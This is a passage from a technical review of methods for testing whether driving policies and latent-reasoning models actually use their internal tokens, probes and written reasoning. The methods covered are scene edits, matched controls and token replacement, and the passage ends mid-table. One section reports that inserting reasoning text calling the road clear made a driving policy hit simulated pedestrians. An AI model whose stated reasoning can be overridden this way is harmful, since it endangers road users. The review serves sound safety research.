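Jeon and colleagues then removed vehicles at random from 10,000 validation scenes and let the behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning policies drive. With every other vehicle gone, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goal, even though an empty road should be easier. The researchers plot this result but give no table of figures. Performance fell less for policies trained on more data.

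They conclude that the policies partly depend on other vehicles in a spurious way. For example, a policy might use traffic to tell where the road goes. But the training data contains very few drives without traffic, so the policies may also drive badly because the whole scene is unfamiliar. Removing only distant vehicles that shouldn't affect the plan would help separate these explanations.

The study also examined the seconds before collisions. For each grid square, the researchers calculated (w − a) / a, where w is the probe's average probability in a short window before the crash and a is its average over whole episodes. If a policy anticipated the crash, this relative change should rise early in the squares near the other vehicle. For behaviour cloning, it was weak and spread over many squares 40, 30 and 20 steps before the crash, and concentrated near the ego vehicle only in the last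 10 steps, which is one second. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about two seconds to stop, even if it brakes hard at 7 metres per second squared. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but its averages came from far fewer collisions.

This is evidence that prediction comes late in crashes, but it doesn't establish that late prediction caused them. The analysis includes only cases in which the policy failed to avoid a collision. If the signal rises just as late when the policy brakes in time, its timing wouldn't explain why the other cases ended in a crash. Repeating the calculation on near misses would test this.

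### Correcting a wrong prediction

To test whether these predictions affect planning, Jeon and colleagues changed the vector for one other vehicle at an early layer:

g′ = g + (α / |S|) × Σ w_s

Here g is the vehicle's original vector, and w_s is the probe's weight vector for the square where the researchers want the model to expect the vehicle at time s. S is the set of future times, and α sets the strength of the change. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and a second probe at a later layer decodes the ego vehicle's plan.

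In "adaptiveness" cases, they moved the other vehicle's predicted path to create a reason for the ego vehicle to change its route or speed, for example by placing it in the ego vehicle's way. In "recovery" cases, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one and checked whether the decoded plan improved. The numbers of successful cases were:

| Model | Adaptiveness | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
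| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The decoded plan changed as expected in 61 to 64 per cent of cases. The behaviour cloning model changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15, so its response depended heavily on what the situation required. The recovery results are the most relevant to safety, but the samples are tiny. With 8 successes in 16 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 25 to 75 per cent.

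A control with random target squares would show how often any change of this size alters the plan. In the few such examples that Jeon and colleagues show, the decoded plan sometimes stayed the same and once became a zigzag. They don't report how often random targets produced an apparent success, so we can't tell how much of the 61 to 64 per cent depends on the content of the correction.

The decoded plan may also differ from what the car would do. The behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning policies output only their next action, so their four-second "plan" is only a probe's estimate. The change could reach the later probe without affecting the action, or affect the action in a way the probe misses. With squares 12.5 metres wide, a probe could also miss a swerve that prevents a crash. Showing that a corrected prediction makes driving safer would require keeping the correction in place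 while the policy drives in the simulator, and counting the collisions.

### Matching on speed, braking and scene type

The most important control for a risk probe is to compare frames that are alike in everything except the hazard. For each frame that precedes a failure, the experimenter finds a frame from the same type of scene, with nearly the same speed and braking, that doesn't precede one. The matched score is the share of pairs in which the probe gives the frame before the failure the higher risk score, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an expected score of 0.5, as it does for ROC-AUC.

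In an invented example, the ego vehicle is moving fast in 80 per cent of frames before a failure and 20 per cent of other frames. One probe outputs 1 when the vehicle is moving fast and 0 otherwise. A second outputs 1 for a cyclist on a collision course. Whatever the speed, it also outputs 1 in 80 per cent of frames before a failure and 20 per cent of other frames. A third probe adds the two outputs.

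| What the probe detects | All frames | Pairs matched on speed |
|---|---|---|
| High speed | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Cyclist on a collision course | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both, added together | 0.90 | 0.80 |

On all frames, the speed and cyclist probes look equally good, and the combined probe looks best. Matching shows that the speed probe has no information about the cyclist and that the combined probe's extra 0.10 came entirely from speed.

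Matching frames on braking can also hide a probe's ability to detect risk. If the policy has already started braking because of the cyclist, a comparison frame with the same braking may contain another hazard, and the probe would score poorly even if it detected both. It is therefore better to match on speed and braking just before the hazard appears. Failures are rare, so some will have no good match, and the experimenter should report how many frames were left out.

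Speed is also a real part of risk. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for the deceleration needed to stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian: v² / (2 × (d − 2)), where v is the vehicle's speed and d is the distance to the pedestrian. If the pedestrian is 10 metres away, doubling the speed from 4 to 8 metres per second raises the required deceleration from 1 to 4 metres per second squared. A good risk token should therefore respond to speed along with other factors, such as distance.

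Yang and colleagues replayed the same recorded frame with the input speed set to 4 or 8 metres per second and the pedestrian either present or edited out. They measured the planned trajectories of six policies, three of them VLA driving policies, but did not examine latent tokens. A probe could use the same four versions of each frame. If a token encodes only speed, removing the pedestrian should leave the probe's score unchanged at both speeds. If it encodes the risk of hitting the pedestrian, the score should fall at both speeds, and by more at 8 metres per second. However, if a policy receives several past images, the input speed may contradict them.

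## Editing the scene to expose shortcuts

Matching frames on speed and braking works only if the recordings contain suitable pairs. If pedestrians nearly always wait at crossings, few frames will show a pedestrian without a crossing or a crossing without a pedestrian. The experimenter can create a missing frame by editing the pedestrian out of the image, leaving the crossing, ego state and route command unchanged, and then run the model again. Knowing which shortcuts to look for helps, and researchers have found several in driving models.

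### Continuing the recent motion

The simplest shortcut is to keep doing what the car was already doing. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced AD-MLP, the network without cameras. Its input is 21 numbers describing the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and the route command. Its average error on nuScenes was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for the camera-based planner VAD-Base. AD-MLP's plans collided slightly more often (0.19 per cent against 0.14), a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. The route command also revealed part of the answer, because it was set to "turn left" whenever the recorded driver moved more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds. Without the command, AD-MLP's error was 0.35 metres.

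Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, traced this result partly to how much of nuScenes is straight driving. A rule that continues straight at the current speed had an average error of 0.83 metres, lower than VAD (1.25 metres) and UniAD (1.03 metres) without ego state. Li and colleagues found that their own planner learned much faster with the ego state, but its image features then responded mostly to the area right around the car, often behind it, instead of the road ahead. They suspect that the planner no longer needed to learn much from the images.

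### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A model can also learn to brake in response to something that braking causes. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a camera that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking now is usually still braking a moment later. A model that brakes only when the light is on makes few errors on recorded data, but on the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

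De Haan and colleagues reproduced this in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen as a number. A model given this number predicted held-out expert actions better than one without it, but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where a model given its past positions predicted the expert better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for a model without them.

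An intervention can show whether a model brakes because of the road or because of the dashboard light. If someone switches the light on while the road stays clear, an expert driver won't brake, but a model that learned the shortcut will. A latent token labelled "risk" could rely on a similar shortcut by encoding the ego vehicle's own deceleration.

### Following the car ahead

The car ahead usually stops for the same lights, queues and pedestrians as the ego vehicle, so a model can often do well by copying it. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) found signs of this copying in GTRS, a planner without a language model. GTRS scores many candidate trajectories and has a separate output for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic lights.

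Motzkus and Bernhard trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vector that GTRS computes for each candidate just before scoring it. An SAE rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a learned set. They named the features by looking at the scenes that activated them most, then set individual features to their average values and measured how each output changed. Changing the "car ahead" features affected every output, including the one for traffic lights. They think GTRS learned that a close lead vehicle often means a junction.

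This is plausible, but many of the scenes that activate a "car ahead" feature may also contain traffic lights, so the feature could respond to both. Motzkus and Bernhard removed whole inputs, such as a camera, but not individual objects. In iPad, a second planner without a language model, removing the rear camera changed none of the features, which suggests that iPad does not use what is behind the car. To test the lead-vehicle shortcut in GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard could have edited out the car ahead and left the red light in place.

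Motzkus and Bernhard also set three features to zero because these seemed to harm several outputs. The extended NAVSIM score (EPDMS) rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for GTRS without an SAE. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, while progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The traffic-light score stayed at 0.999, so this result gives little evidence about the lead-vehicle shortcut. The change made GTRS more cautious, and they report no comparison with zeroing three randomly chosen features, so we can't tell whether the change removed a specific error.

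### Newer benchmarks and VLA driving policies

Ego state alone is not enough to score well on harder benchmarks. On *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark with more varied driving than nuScenes, AD-MLP had the highest open-loop error of the models tested and a success rate of 1 per cent. But a model that uses its cameras could still rely too much on ego state when there is a hazard.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, looked for shortcuts in Alpamayo-1.5, a VLA driving policy that writes out its reasoning and then generates a 6.4-second trajectory. They removed one input at a time from 120 recorded clips. Removing the ego history changed how far the car planned to travel about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and about 12 times as much on clips of rare events such as roadworks. The cameras mattered much more for sideways movement.

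Some of this is physics, since a car's current speed largely determines how far it will go in the next few seconds. More worryingly, 58.1 per cent of the planned trajectories ran into a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead in simulated scenes that were each paired with a version identical except for the missing obstacle. In a closed-loop test with a stationary car 40 metres ahead, front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five, though gentle braking of at most 1.4 metres per second squared would have been enough to avoid a collision.

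Cercola and colleagues ran shorter checks on two other models. Senna, a VLA model that outputs driving decisions in words, chose to slow down or stop in 12 per cent of scenes with a hazard and 12 per cent of scenes without one, even though it often mentioned the stopped vehicle. VaVAM, a video-based policy without a language model, receives no ego state, though it can still infer its speed from the video. It collided in the same scenes as Alpamayo-1.5 and at the same rate, so withholding the ego state may not be enough to fix the problem.

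### How to run the test

The experimenter runs the model on the original scene O and on an edited scene R, from which one cause is missing, with the same ego state and route command. Two numbers describe the response:

token shift = ‖z(O) − z(R)‖

plan shift = average over time of ‖τ_t(O) − τ_t(R)‖

Here z is the token and τ_t is the planned position at time t. If the planner samples trajectories at random, both runs should use the same random seed.

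Almost any change to the pixels will move a continuous token a little, so the experimenter needs an irrelevant edit for comparison. If the relevant edit removes a pedestrian, the irrelevant one could remove a litter bin of similar size, contrast and position in the image. The token counts as having moved if the relevant edit shifts it clearly more than irrelevant edits do. The size of the shift doesn't show what changed, so it also helps to check whether the output of an already trained pedestrian probe falls.

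Another edit should target the suspected shortcut, for example by erasing the painted crossing but leaving the pedestrian. In an earlier example, a token's activation was 0.7 for a pedestrian plus 0.3 for a crossing. Removing the pedestrian would lower the activation by 0.7 and removing the crossing would lower it by 0.3, so the two edits would show how much the token depends on each.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts visible objects into three groups, which is useful for choosing what to remove. An object is active if its absence over the past two seconds would have changed the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration or heading. A dormant object has no such effect yet but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian at the kerb who might step out. Every other visible object is a distractor, such as a parked car well out of the way. Removing an active object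 should change the plan, but removing a distractor should not. Removing a dormant object is an especially useful test of a risk token, which should change even if the plan stays the same.

These categories are hard to assign automatically. Chembu and colleagues had a language model draft a graph of causes for each scene, and human reviewers had to correct 46 per cent of the graphs. They then tested ten driving VLA models by describing changes to the scene in text. Most models either overreacted or kept to the trajectory for the original scene. Because the images still showed the original scene, the models may have failed at following a hypothetical description rather than at responding to what they saw.

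### Changing the ego state instead

In the reverse test, the experimenter changes the ego state and leaves the images alone. Li and colleagues did both to VAD and measured its average distance from the recorded trajectory:

| Change to VAD's input | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| Blank images | 0.46 m |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m |
| Speed increased by half | 3.20 m |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m |

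With blank images, VAD could detect nothing, yet its error grew by only 9 centimetres. The collision rate of its plans rose from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent, so the images had some value.

The speed results are easier to misread because a slower car should plan a shorter path, so a large change in the plan is not in itself a fault. The errors at half speed and at one and a half times the speed are both about half the error at zero speed, which suggests that VAD stretched or shrank its plan almost in proportion to the speed it received. How a latent token should respond depends on its label. When only the speed changes, a token for collision risk should change, but a token for "pedestrian present" should hardly change.

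### Removing a pedestrian or making it look like night

Yang and colleagues provide the fullest set of results on real images. They used pairs of edits to diagnose three planners without a language model (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2) and three VLA driving policies (SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5).

One edit removed a pedestrian by locating the person from the dataset's 3D annotations, tracing the outline with a segmentation network and filling the gap with an inpainting network. The other edit made the same frame look more like night by darkening it, weakening the colours, and adding noise and a blue tint. An independent object detector found the pedestrian in 100 per cent of the original images, 8.5 per cent of those with the pedestrian removed and 89.9 per cent of the night-style ones, so the removals mostly worked and the night-style edit mostly left the pedestrian visible.

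Yang and colleagues call the plan shift from removing the pedestrian F and the plan shift from the night-style edit I. They averaged both over the first 2.5 seconds of the plan. The results below come from nuScenes frames with a pedestrian near the car's path:

| Policy | Planned distance relative to human driver | Average F / average I | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian removed |
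|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |

The collision columns show how often the plan hit the pedestrian's recorded future position when the researchers set the input speed to 8 metres per second. In the last column, the policy couldn't see the pedestrian, but collisions with that position still counted. Seeing the pedestrian changed the collision rate by at most 3.9 percentage points. DiffusionDrive seldom reached the pedestrian because it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver.

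The researchers then looked for genuine avoidance in 246 NAVSIM scenes, using the recorded speed and speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. They selected the cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 metre of the pedestrian's recorded future path. Including the pedestrian both shifted the plan and increased the average clearance by at least 0.5 metres in only 15 of these 787 cases, or 1.9 per cent. The threshold for the shift isn't strict, because constant extra braking of a shifts the plan by an average of a × 2.5² / 6 metres, so even 0.5 metres per second squared would be enough.

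The plan moved in 121 cases, but clearance to the pedestrian increased in only 43 of them and decreased in 42. SimLingo's plan moved closer to the pedestrian in 32 cases and further away in 13, but the model was trained only in simulation and was tested here on real images.

The comparison with night-style images is weaker evidence than the avoidance results because the night-style edit changes every pixel, while removing a pedestrian changes only a small part of the image. A careful driver might also slow down at night, but that doesn't explain the results for DiffusionDrive, SimLingo and LTF, which planned to go 37, 16 and 12 per cent faster.

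Yang and colleagues ran a better-matched control by pasting inpainted patches onto empty road. These patches moved the plans only 5 to 17 per cent as much as removing a pedestrian did. The policies therefore respond to the pedestrian and not just to traces of the editing, but seldom in a way that avoids a collision.

The amount of data needed depends on the question. Fourteen frames were enough to show that the night-style edit moved every policy's plan more than removing the pedestrian did. Yang and colleagues estimate that detecting a response to the hazard could take between 57 and 1,326 frames, because few frames require the policy to respond.

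### Four possible outcomes

Yang and colleagues measured only plans. When an experimenter also measures the token, a relevant edit has four possible outcomes:

| | Plan moves | Plan stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Token moves** | The token may carry the information to the planner | The planner makes little use of the information, or the right plan is the same |
| **Token stays** | The information reaches the planner another way | The model misses the cause, or the edit failed |

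If editing the scene changes both the latent tokens and the plan, the latent tokens still might not have caused the plan to change. In a policy with a bypass path, such as OneVL, removing a pedestrian could also change the plan through the image tokens. Only replacing the latent tokens would show which path changed the plan.

Cercola and colleagues found something close to the second outcome, in which the token changes but the plan doesn't. They trained a linear decoder on Alpamayo-1.5's visual tokens, and it distinguished scenes with an obstacle from the same scenes without it almost perfectly (ROC-AUC 0.998). Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres ahead, the policy planned to drive into it. The plans did change somewhat, and at 8 metres most had the car brake almost to a stop, but too late.

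The researchers also tested whether the planner could produce a safe stop at all. They left the weights unchanged and added a penalty, during trajectory generation, for going past a safe stopping point. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of trajectories that hit it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent, so the planner could brake in most cases.

However, the decoder result doesn't prove that the visual tokens encode a hazard, because the decoder only had to detect an object. When Cercola and colleagues retrained their decoders for a second simulator, the decoders distinguished vehicles from empty road more easily than stopped vehicles from moving ones. The visual tokens may therefore encode "car ahead" more clearly than "stopped car in the way", which braking depends on.

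If the plan changes but the token doesn't, the planner got the information through a bypass path or from another token. This is evidence against the designer's label, at least for the edited cause. It shouldn't happen in ORION, which has no bypass path, so there it would suggest a measurement error. If neither changes, the experimenter should check with a detector that the edit worked, then try an edit that is certain to matter, such as a wall across the road.

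### How edits mislead

An inpainted patch can look like a smudge or a new object, and the model may react to that. A detector check doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that the pedestrian is gone. Pasting similar patches onto empty road measures this reaction directly. The edit must also be consistent across inputs. Yang and colleagues edited only the front camera, so they kept only frames in which the pedestrian appeared in no other view. They also deleted the pedestrian's laser-scanner points for DiffusionDriveV2, which uses them. If a policy receives several past frames, the pedestrian must be removed from all of them.

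Many edits change more than one possible cause of the model's behaviour. Removing a lead vehicle may reveal a traffic light behind it, and removing a pedestrian may leave other cars waiting for no visible reason. When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles, the scene also became unlike most of the training data. Cercola and colleagues rotated a stopped car 8 metres ahead until it stood across the lane. The share of written reasoning that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Rotating the car also changes how it looks and how much of the lane it blocks, so they treat this result only as supporting evidence that the plan depends little on the written reasoning.

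In many scenes, the edit doesn't change the right plan, so a policy that is driving correctly can look insensitive. The car was standing still in most of Yang and colleagues' NAVSIM scenes, so they added the higher speeds. Cercola and colleagues' 273 recorded scenes have a similar problem. The planned distance correlated with the ego vehicle's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to a stationary object ahead (0.01). Most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb that required no braking, so a good driver's plans might show the same pattern.

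Another test stopped the lead vehicle in 38 simulated scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5 hit it in 42 per cent of them. In 14 of the 38, the car would not have hit it even without braking. In the other 24, Alpamayo-1.5 hit it 54 per cent of the time.

How researchers select these scenes can also affect the comparison. Yang and colleagues counted a scene as needing a reaction if the policy's own plan, made without seeing the pedestrian, came too close to them. Fewer scenes will qualify for a policy that plans short trajectories, so each policy is tested on a different set. Experimenters can avoid this by using only speed and distance to decide which scenes require braking, before running any policy.

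## Replacing the tokens to see whether the planner uses them

Unlike a scene edit, a replacement test can show whether the planner responds to the scene through a latent token or along a bypass path. The experimenter keeps the scene fixed, runs the model up to the latent token, swaps that token for another vector, and runs the planner from there.

In the notation of causal inference, the experimenter samples from

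P(τ | do(Z = z′), x)

where τ is the trajectory, x is the scene, Z is the token and z′ is the vector that replaces it. As before, the "do" means that the experimenter sets the token to z′ and doesn't select scenes in which it already had that value. The car's speed, the camera images and everything else stay the same, so only the token can account for a change in the plan.

Two numbers describe the effect. One is the plan shift, as in a scene edit, but between the trajectories planned with z and with z′. The other is the score loss:

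score loss = score with z − score with z′

The score loss is easier to interpret, but a plan can change without affecting its score, so it is worth reporting both.

The replacement also has to be complete. If an experimenter changes the token only at layer 20, later positions in the sequence still contain information from the original token that reached them at earlier layers. The experimenter can check the procedure by replacing the token with itself, which should change nothing. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran this check before replacing the written reasoning of driving policies, and the difference was exactly zero in all 24 experiments.

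### Choosing a replacement

| Replacement | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The number of tokens | All content, and the vector's usual size |
| Random noise | The number of tokens, and their usual size if the noise matches it | All content |
| Average token over the dataset | Whatever all scenes have in common | Everything specific to this scene |
| Token from another scene | A realistic vector | The match between token and scene |
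| The same tokens in a different order | All content | The order |
| Features of the current scene, repeated | Information about the present | Any prediction of change |
| Features of the true future | The token's role in the model | Errors in the prediction |

No single replacement is enough to show whether the planner uses a token's content. If replacing the token with zeros lowers the score, the content may have mattered, or the planner may behave badly whenever it receives zeros. A token from another scene avoids that problem but adds false information, which can be worse than having none. The average token may also be unlike any token the planner has received, for example if half the tokens encode a left turn and half a right turn.

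### Replacing ForeDrive's predicted futures

Wang and colleagues tried six replacements on ForeDrive, the planner without a language model that predicts image features 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds ahead. They used a version without two of its other components, so that the predictions could affect the plan only through the image features, and tested it on all 12,147 NAVSIM test scenes:

| What the planner received | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision | PDM score |
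|---|---|---|---|---|
| True future features | 97.0 | 83.5 | 96.0 | 89.6 |
| Its own predictions | 97.1 | 83.6 | 95.4 | 89.4 |
| Predictions in shuffled order | 97.1 | 83.6 | 95.4 | 89.4 |
| Predictions with 75% of tokens dropped | 96.7 | 82.7 | 95.7 | 89.0 |
| Zeros | 95.8 | 81.2 | 95.9 | 88.0 |
| Current features, repeated | 95.6 | 81.7 | 93.7 | 87.0 |
| Predictions from another scene | 95.9 | 81.7 | 93.2 | 87.0 |

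The planner uses the predictions, since it drives worse with the wrong ones, but it seems to need only a small part of them. Each of the four times has 512 tokens, and dropping three quarters of these 2,048 tokens lowered the score by just 0.4 points.

Replacing the predictions with zeros lowered the planner's score by 1.4 points, but this overstates how useful the predictions are. When Wang and colleagues trained the same planner without predictions, it scored 88.9, only 0.5 points below normal. The planner probably lost the other 0.9 points because it had learned to expect predictions, rather than because the zeros removed information it couldn't get from the current image.

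Replacing the predictions with ones from another scene hurt driving more than replacing them with zeros. With zeros, the car made less progress and left the drivable area more often, but its time-to-collision score rose slightly, so it seems to have driven more cautiously. With predictions from another scene, that score fell by 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the planner can give little weight to nearly empty inputs but still relies on realistic ones with the wrong content. This happened even though ForeDrive's planner always receives the current image tokens too, so a bypass path doesn't protect a planner from bad latent tokens.

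The shuffling result is the most relevant to claims about foresight. If ForeDrive planned by using its predictions in sequence, first for one second ahead and then for two, their order should matter. Wang and colleagues put the predictions in the wrong time slots, so that features for 4 seconds ahead could be labelled as 1 second ahead. Every part of the score stayed the same to one decimal place.

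The predictions may still provide more than extra detail about the present. Repeating the current features lowered the score by 2.4 points, and their format probably didn't cause the drop, because the true future features also come straight from an image encoder and the planner performed well with them. The planner may therefore use information about how the scene will change, but not about when. This is not conclusive, because four identical sets of features are an unusual input.

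The order of the tokens contains information that the planner doesn't use. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small network as a probe to predict the recorded trajectory from ForeDrive's predicted features. Its average error was 1.55 metres, rising to 2.52 metres when they shuffled the features.

With the true future features in their normal order, the small network's error was 2.10 metres, also worse than with ForeDrive's own predictions. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that joint training with the planner makes the predictions more useful for planning. But the network that makes the predictions also receives the ego state, while the true future features come only from images. Some of the predictions' advantage may therefore come from the car's own speed.

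The same possibility complicates the result for predictions from another scene. They may carry the wrong speed as well as the wrong pedestrians and road layout, and any of these errors could harm the plan. An experimenter could separate these effects by taking the replacement from a scene with nearly the same ego state and route command. If the loss in performance disappeared, the planner had probably been using the tokens as another source of information about the car's own motion.

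### Models that answer questions about images

Researchers have run more replacement tests on latent visual reasoning models. These are vision-language models that answer questions about images by generating a short series of latent vectors before the answer. Designers train these vectors to resemble the features of a helper image, often an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the picture.

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four such models: LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. They replaced the latent vectors with zeros, noise or features from an unrelated image, or skipped them. On two benchmarks, BLINK and V\*, every model had at least one uninformative replacement that kept its accuracy within 2 percentage points of the original. LVR answered 68 per cent of BLINK questions correctly with its own vectors and 76 per cent with zeros.

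Requiring a match with "at least one" replacement lets the researchers pick the best of four results, which makes the match look closer than it is on a small test. V\* has 191 questions, so 2 points is about four answers. Viveiros and colleagues reply that one matching replacement is enough to show that the model can reach the same accuracy without its latent vectors, which is right in principle. The significance tests are more convincing than the close scores, since no model did significantly better with its own vectors than with every replacement.

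Poor latent vectors can't fully explain this. On VisCoT, the source of much of the training data, the researchers also supplied vectors computed from the true helper image, and accuracy rose by only 0 to 4 points.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, divided the question into two links:

input → latent tokens → answer

The tokens can carry information from the image to the answer only if the input affects the tokens and the tokens affect the answer. A test of the first link compared the latent vectors that Monet and LVR produced for 100 varied questions. A third model, Mirage, was tested on the task it was trained for, finding a path around obstacles. In all three models, vectors from different images were highly similar, and became more so as the model generated more of them.

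To test the link from tokens to answer, they set all of Monet's latent vectors to the same vector. Its accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V\* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks. Both links therefore seemed weak.

The similarity result doesn't rule out useful information in the latent vectors, because they could share a large common part and still differ in a small part that matters. Li and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, yet the second number is enough to tell them apart. A better test is whether Monet can answer questions using the vectors without the image. Li and colleagues wrote 30 questions about image regions that Monet had already examined and gave it only its latent vectors. Monet did worse than a baseline that guessed from the text, whereas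 it scored 76.67 per cent with the original image.

These models don't drive, and their training gives them little reason to use the latent vectors, because a crop contains nothing that isn't already in the original image. Viveiros and colleagues confirmed this by training LanteRn with content-free placeholders, which scored 79 per cent, the same as a version that received the true latent vectors. The retraining studies of OneVL and LaST-VLA lack this control.

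### Are latent vectors critical in text models?

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach a much more positive conclusion about language models that reason in latent vectors without images. They call the early vectors "causally critical". Their results are below, where a flip is a change in the model's final answer:

| Change | Answers that flipped |
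|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards the answer | 21.5% |
| Move an early vector to make the right answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Insert the latent vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

The removal results don't support the word "critical" very well. Almost 90 per cent of answers stayed the same with no latent vectors, and keeping the first vector reduced the share of answers that changed by only 2 percentage points.

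Edits aimed at the answer flipped the most answers. One of them moves the vector in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely. This shows that the answer is sensitive to the vector, but not that the model normally stores its reasoning there. Inserting vectors from real problems comes closer to testing normal use. Those vectors flipped 2.5 per cent of answers, while written reasoning flipped 38 times as many.

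Chang and colleagues also report that the inserted vectors moved the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a transfer of the reasoning plan. If movement in either direction were equally likely, chance alone would give about 50 per cent.

Their results are therefore closer to those from image models than the conclusions suggest. The importance of latent vectors may also depend on the task. Viveiros and colleagues cite a study by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who could shorten or remove the latent vectors of text models without affecting logical reasoning, but found that the vectors played a larger role in mathematics.

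### Large effects from unnatural replacements

A replacement can have a large effect even if the model doesn't use the token's content. Viveiros and colleagues found that one version of Monet scored 76 per cent on VisCoT with its latent vectors and 78 per cent without them, so it didn't need them. Replacing the vectors with zeros still lowered accuracy to 41 per cent. The zeros themselves caused this drop, probably because Monet had never received such vectors in training. If they had tested only the zeros, the drop would have looked like strong evidence that Monet relies on the vectors.

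Li and colleagues saw something similar in Mirage. Setting its latent vectors close to zero made one version repeat itself and sharply lowered its accuracy. Replacing the vectors with noise of the same mean and spread made almost no difference.

Nguyen and colleagues found the clearest example in driving, although they replaced written reasoning and not latent tokens. They took a piece of reasoning that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty road. They then measured how it changed the distance ORION planned to cover in 3 seconds:

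| Inserted text | Steps with a shorter plan | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that preceded braking | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

The text affects the plan, but its meaning doesn't seem to matter. Of the several passages that Nguyen and colleagues wrote, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual. ORION's planner receives only the planning token, so that passage must have changed the token. Someone who tested only the original reasoning could easily have concluded that the token carried an intention to brake from the text to the planner.

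Simply comparing the text with the car's behaviour would have been just as misleading. ORION's stated intention agreed with its action in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation and distance. For Alpamayo v1.5, another VLA driving policy, agreement fell as low as 13 per cent, yet its plans changed with the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in 2 seconds by 0.346 metres, and text about a car shortened it by 0.391 metres. Text telling it to accelerate lengthened the distance by 0.083 metres.

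The effect grew when the policy was driving. With the text about a car inserted throughout, Alpamayo v1.5 had covered 20.1 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. A small change in each plan can add up over many plans, especially if the policy also tends to continue its recent motion. This helps explain the apparent conflict with Cercola and colleagues, who found that large changes in Alpamayo's reasoning came with a change of only 0.41 metres in its planned distance.

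Nguyen and colleagues then placed obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text describing the road as clear. Alpamayo v1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in 4 of 4 trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in 3 of 4. It stopped for a stationary car every time. The text could override the policy's visual input when the obstacle was small, but not when it filled the lane. However, Alpamayo had trained on real images, and it may have recognised simulated ones poorly and so relied more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues treat these effect sizes as upper bounds.

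The replacement for a latent token should come from a real scene where possible, and its vector length and distance from real tokens should be within the normal range. The experimenter should try several replacements that remove the same content, because a planner that relies on that content should do worse with all of them. It also helps to predict beforehand how the car's behavior will change. An unnatural vector might make the car brake, but it is unlikely to make the car brake for a "pedestrian" token and speed up for an "empty road" token.

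### Why a planner can seem not to use a token

The opposite mistake is to conclude from an unchanged plan that the planner never uses the token. The same information may reach the planner through both the token and the image, with either one enough to make the car brake. If so, replacing the token has no effect because the planner still gets the information from the image.

An experimenter can detect this by combining a replacement test with a scene edit. The model runs on a scene with a pedestrian and on the same scene with the pedestrian removed, and the experimenter then swaps the tokens between the two runs. Here are invented planned speeds for two planners, in metres per second:

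| Images | Token comes from | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|---|
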